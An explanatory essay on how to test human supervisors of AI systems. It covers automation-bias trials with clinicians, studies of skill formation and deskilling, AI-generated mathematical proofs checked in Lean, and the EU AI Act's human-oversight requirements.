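### With good advice and with bad

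Leila's test can't show why she missed six errors. She may not have known the right drug, or she may have known it and let the AI talk her out of it. To find out, the examiner needs to test her on some cases without the AI, some with correct advice from it and some with wrong advice.

In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this and other trials, notes that visual explanations of the AI's predictions didn't get rid of the harm.

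Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it can produce errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A test that contains only wrong recommendations won't detect errors of omission, so it should also include cases where the AI should have raised an alarm but didn't.

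Over-reliance is a much older problem than chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. If they are right, a pharmacist who does well when tested in a quiet room may do badly with a queue at the counter, so the hospital should test her at her usual workload.

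Knowing about the problem may not prevent it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) cites a 2025 randomised trial of physicians who had already been trained in AI literacy. In that trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases. For half of the doctors, they put errors into three of the six. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on each by about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice.

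In some studies, supervisors seem to adopt an AI's errors very rarely because the rate includes cases where the AI was right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read samples with and without AI. In only 12 of 5,264 readings with AI (0.2%) did a pathologist lose a correct diagnosis by adopting the model's wrong one. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the pathologists lost a correct diagnosis this way in 10% of the readings where they could have. The 0.2% is useful for deciding whether to buy the system, which improved diagnoses more often than it spoiled them, but the 10% is a better measure of how well the pathologists supervised it.

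*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) has a similar difficulty. Medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched their answer to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as about 7%, or 38 out of 560. The 560 includes assessments on which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

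According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking experts to answer before they see the AI's advice reduces over-reliance, whereas explanations can increase it unless checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. The first answer also shows the examiner what the supervisor would have done unaided. This takes more time, though, because the pharmacist has to work through every case herself.

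The examiner should also score the AI without a supervisor. *AI Consilium* reviews trials of doctors using AI. In a 2024 trial, GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though it did well by itself. In a 2025 trial, it raised their scores on managing patients, but they took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Doctors with AI didn't clearly beat the AI alone in either of the two later trials. If the same is true of the hospital's system, its pharmacists may be adding little besides delay, at least on cases like those tested.

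### Skills that never form

A supervisor who has always worked with AI may never have learned to do the job without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and debugging, but not writing code, since an AI can easily fix syntax errors.

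Anthropic, which ran the programme behind the study, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The biggest difference was on debugging, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about debugging by running into errors and fixing them.

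How developers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have chosen the approaches that scored higher.

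In the first two pilots, about 35% and 25% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, even after a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people who hand a whole task to a model learn less from it, but objects to other conclusions. He points out that half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code, and that the other AI users were 25% faster. He also finds GPT-4o an odd choice when much better models existed, and argues that faster workers get more chances to learn. A developer who learns 75% as much from each task would need to finish a third more tasks to learn as much overall. She might manage that, but the extra tasks would make up the difference only if they taught her what she had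 missed, and someone who never debugs could finish 100 tasks without learning how.

The study also lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that workplace usage data show people applying skills they already have but don't show whether they are forming new ones, and that nobody has yet proved that AI is eroding learning at scale. The results of controlled studies mostly agree with Shen and Tamkin's. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with optional help, then without it again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last phase. People who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so the researchers measured everyone's performance beforehand.

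*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a site that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Programmers who showed signs of AI-style practice tended to improve more slowly, except those who appeared on the rosters of elite contests. This is probably because those contests ban AI, so the people they admit use it to practise more rather than to avoid practising. When two programmers hand in the same work with AI, a test without it may be the only way to tell which of them learned anything.

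### Skills that fade

Experienced people might also lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared only procedures done without the AI, from the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5.

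If AI caused the drop, three months was enough to make experienced doctors noticeably worse. But the study wasn't randomised, so the drop could have other causes. The patients may have differed, the season did differ, and detection may have been falling anyway.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

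| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that interval, but its own interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with it. The two studies also counted different things.

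Norway's result offers only limited reassurance about the inexperienced doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp hardly changed (odds ratio 1.03) once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each procedure. But the average procedure in the last phase took place about 17 months after the average one in the first, and beginners should improve in that time, so a small loss from AI could have cancelled out the gain from practice. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

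Together, the studies leave it uncertain whether AI makes experienced endoscopists worse. A hospital could test this in its own staff by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days and counting what they find.

### Solo ability and joint ability

If unaided skill and skill with AI were the same thing, a hospital would need only one test. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered questions alone and with a chatbot. They used a relative of the exam model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on ability and difficulty, but gave each person two abilities. In simplified form, the chance that person $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

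$$P_{\text{alone}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}} \qquad P_{\text{with AI}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\kappa_i - b_j)}}$$

where $b_j$ is the difficulty of the question, $\theta_i$ is what the person can do alone and $\kappa_i$ is what they can do with the AI. Because the same difficulty appears in both, the model can separate someone who is good with AI from someone who happened to get easy questions.

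The two abilities were distinct. People who were better at working out what others know and think did better when working with the AI, but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann report on their project page that GPT-4o raised scores by an average of 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, by 23.

This is a good reason to test supervisors both ways, but joint ability here means getting the right answer with a chatbot's help. Someone who copied every answer would also score higher with the chatbot if it was better than they were. Catching the chatbot's mistakes is a narrower skill, and testing it requires the wrong-advice condition.

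### Does a supervisor need skill without tools?

Goedecke would probably say she mostly doesn't. In his view, companies pay engineers to deliver working software, and avoiding a tool that speeds this up makes them worse at the job. Nobody expects an accountant to do long division, and a hospital with a drug reference in every room gains little from testing what its pharmacists have memorized. A rule that people may supervise only what they could do themselves would also lose much of the benefit of AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do, and 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach.

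But a supervisor's tools tend to fail on the same cases as the AI she is supervising. Choudhuri observes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. Suppose a second model checks the hospital's 100 recommendations, catches 14 of the 20 errors and raises eight false alarms. A pharmacist who simply passes on its verdicts will have an index of 1.8, the same as Leila's, even though she adds nothing to the model's check. A rater who hands the judging to a chatbot creates the same problem, but the rules may allow the pharmacist to do it.

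So the examiner should let her use whatever she will have at work, score the tools alone too, and then look at the six errors that the second model missed and the eight correct outputs it wrongly flagged. Her decisions on those 14 cases show what she adds to the tools. To do well on them, she needs at least enough knowledge of her own to notice when a verdict looks odd and to know what to look up, but she doesn't need to be able to do everything the AI does. A separate test without tools makes sense if she will sometimes have to work without them, or if the hospital wants to know whether her skills are fading.

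### Approving work beyond one's own ability

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data by reading exponentially less of the data than an ordinary computer needs to. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

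Scott Aaronson, who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons for believing it anyway: Lean had certified it, and human experts had worked through and understood it. Four of those experts, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, had also written an exposition for others.

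Lean guarantees that the conclusion follows, but a person still has to check that the conclusion is the one everybody wanted. The conjecture is about polynomials that take values between 0 and 1 on strings of bits. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all strings. PSI gives the example

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

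Flipping $x_4$ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping $x_1$ changes the value by 0.2, but only when $x_2$ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that, however many bits there are, some bit's influence is at least a fixed power of $v/d$, where $v$ is the variance of the polynomial and $d$ is its degree.

Someone who could never have found the proof can still understand that definition, and an examiner can test whether they do. For a fixed variance, the proof gives an influence of roughly $1/d^6$. The examiner could seed an error by changing this to $1/2^d$ in the formal statement. Lean would still accept a valid proof of the altered statement, but the new bound would shrink too fast to rule out an exponential quantum advantage. At degree 100, $d^6$ is $10^{12}$ and $2^d$ is about $10^{30}$. A supervisor can do useful work by catching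 this error, even without understanding the proof.

The experts also know why the theorem is true and which ideas might work on another problem, which is what an examiner means by understanding. Often a proof has a certificate but nobody understands it yet. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, some of them with Lean certificates, and Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent her career on that conjecture and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker form of another theorem in 2016, presumes that an AI proof of the stronger form is correct, partly because he had heard of a Lean version. That is sensible, but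 he is then relying on Lean, so an examiner shouldn't count his trust as a second check of the proof.

Most supervised work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. A program's automated tests come closest, but they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. For a treatment plan or a legal opinion, the supervisor has to check the parts she can follow, such as whether a cited source supports a claim, and refer the rest to someone else.

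Seeding errors still works here, because an examiner who alters a correct output knows where the error is, even if they couldn't have produced the output themselves. But the examiner needs a specialist to confirm that the original was correct and that the change made it wrong. When the AI is more capable than the people who mark the test, the answer key will list some correct output as errors because the markers misjudged it.

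### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the text as amended in July 2026. Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can, as appropriate, understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, border, migration and asylum work where the law considers it disproportionate.

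According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must themselves assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months, which would let an auditor look for a supervisor who has never overruled the system.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but under the amended *Article 113* they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and marking exams. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the annotated text of *Article 26*.

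Neither article sets a test or a pass mark for overseers. The same amendments also weakened the duty on organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that organisations now have to take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competence, but an organisation could try to meet that requirement with a training course and a certificate of attendance. The doctors in the 2025 trial had taken such a course, and wrong advice still misled them. A record of how many seeded errors each overseer caught, and how many false alarms they raised, would be much better evidence of competence.
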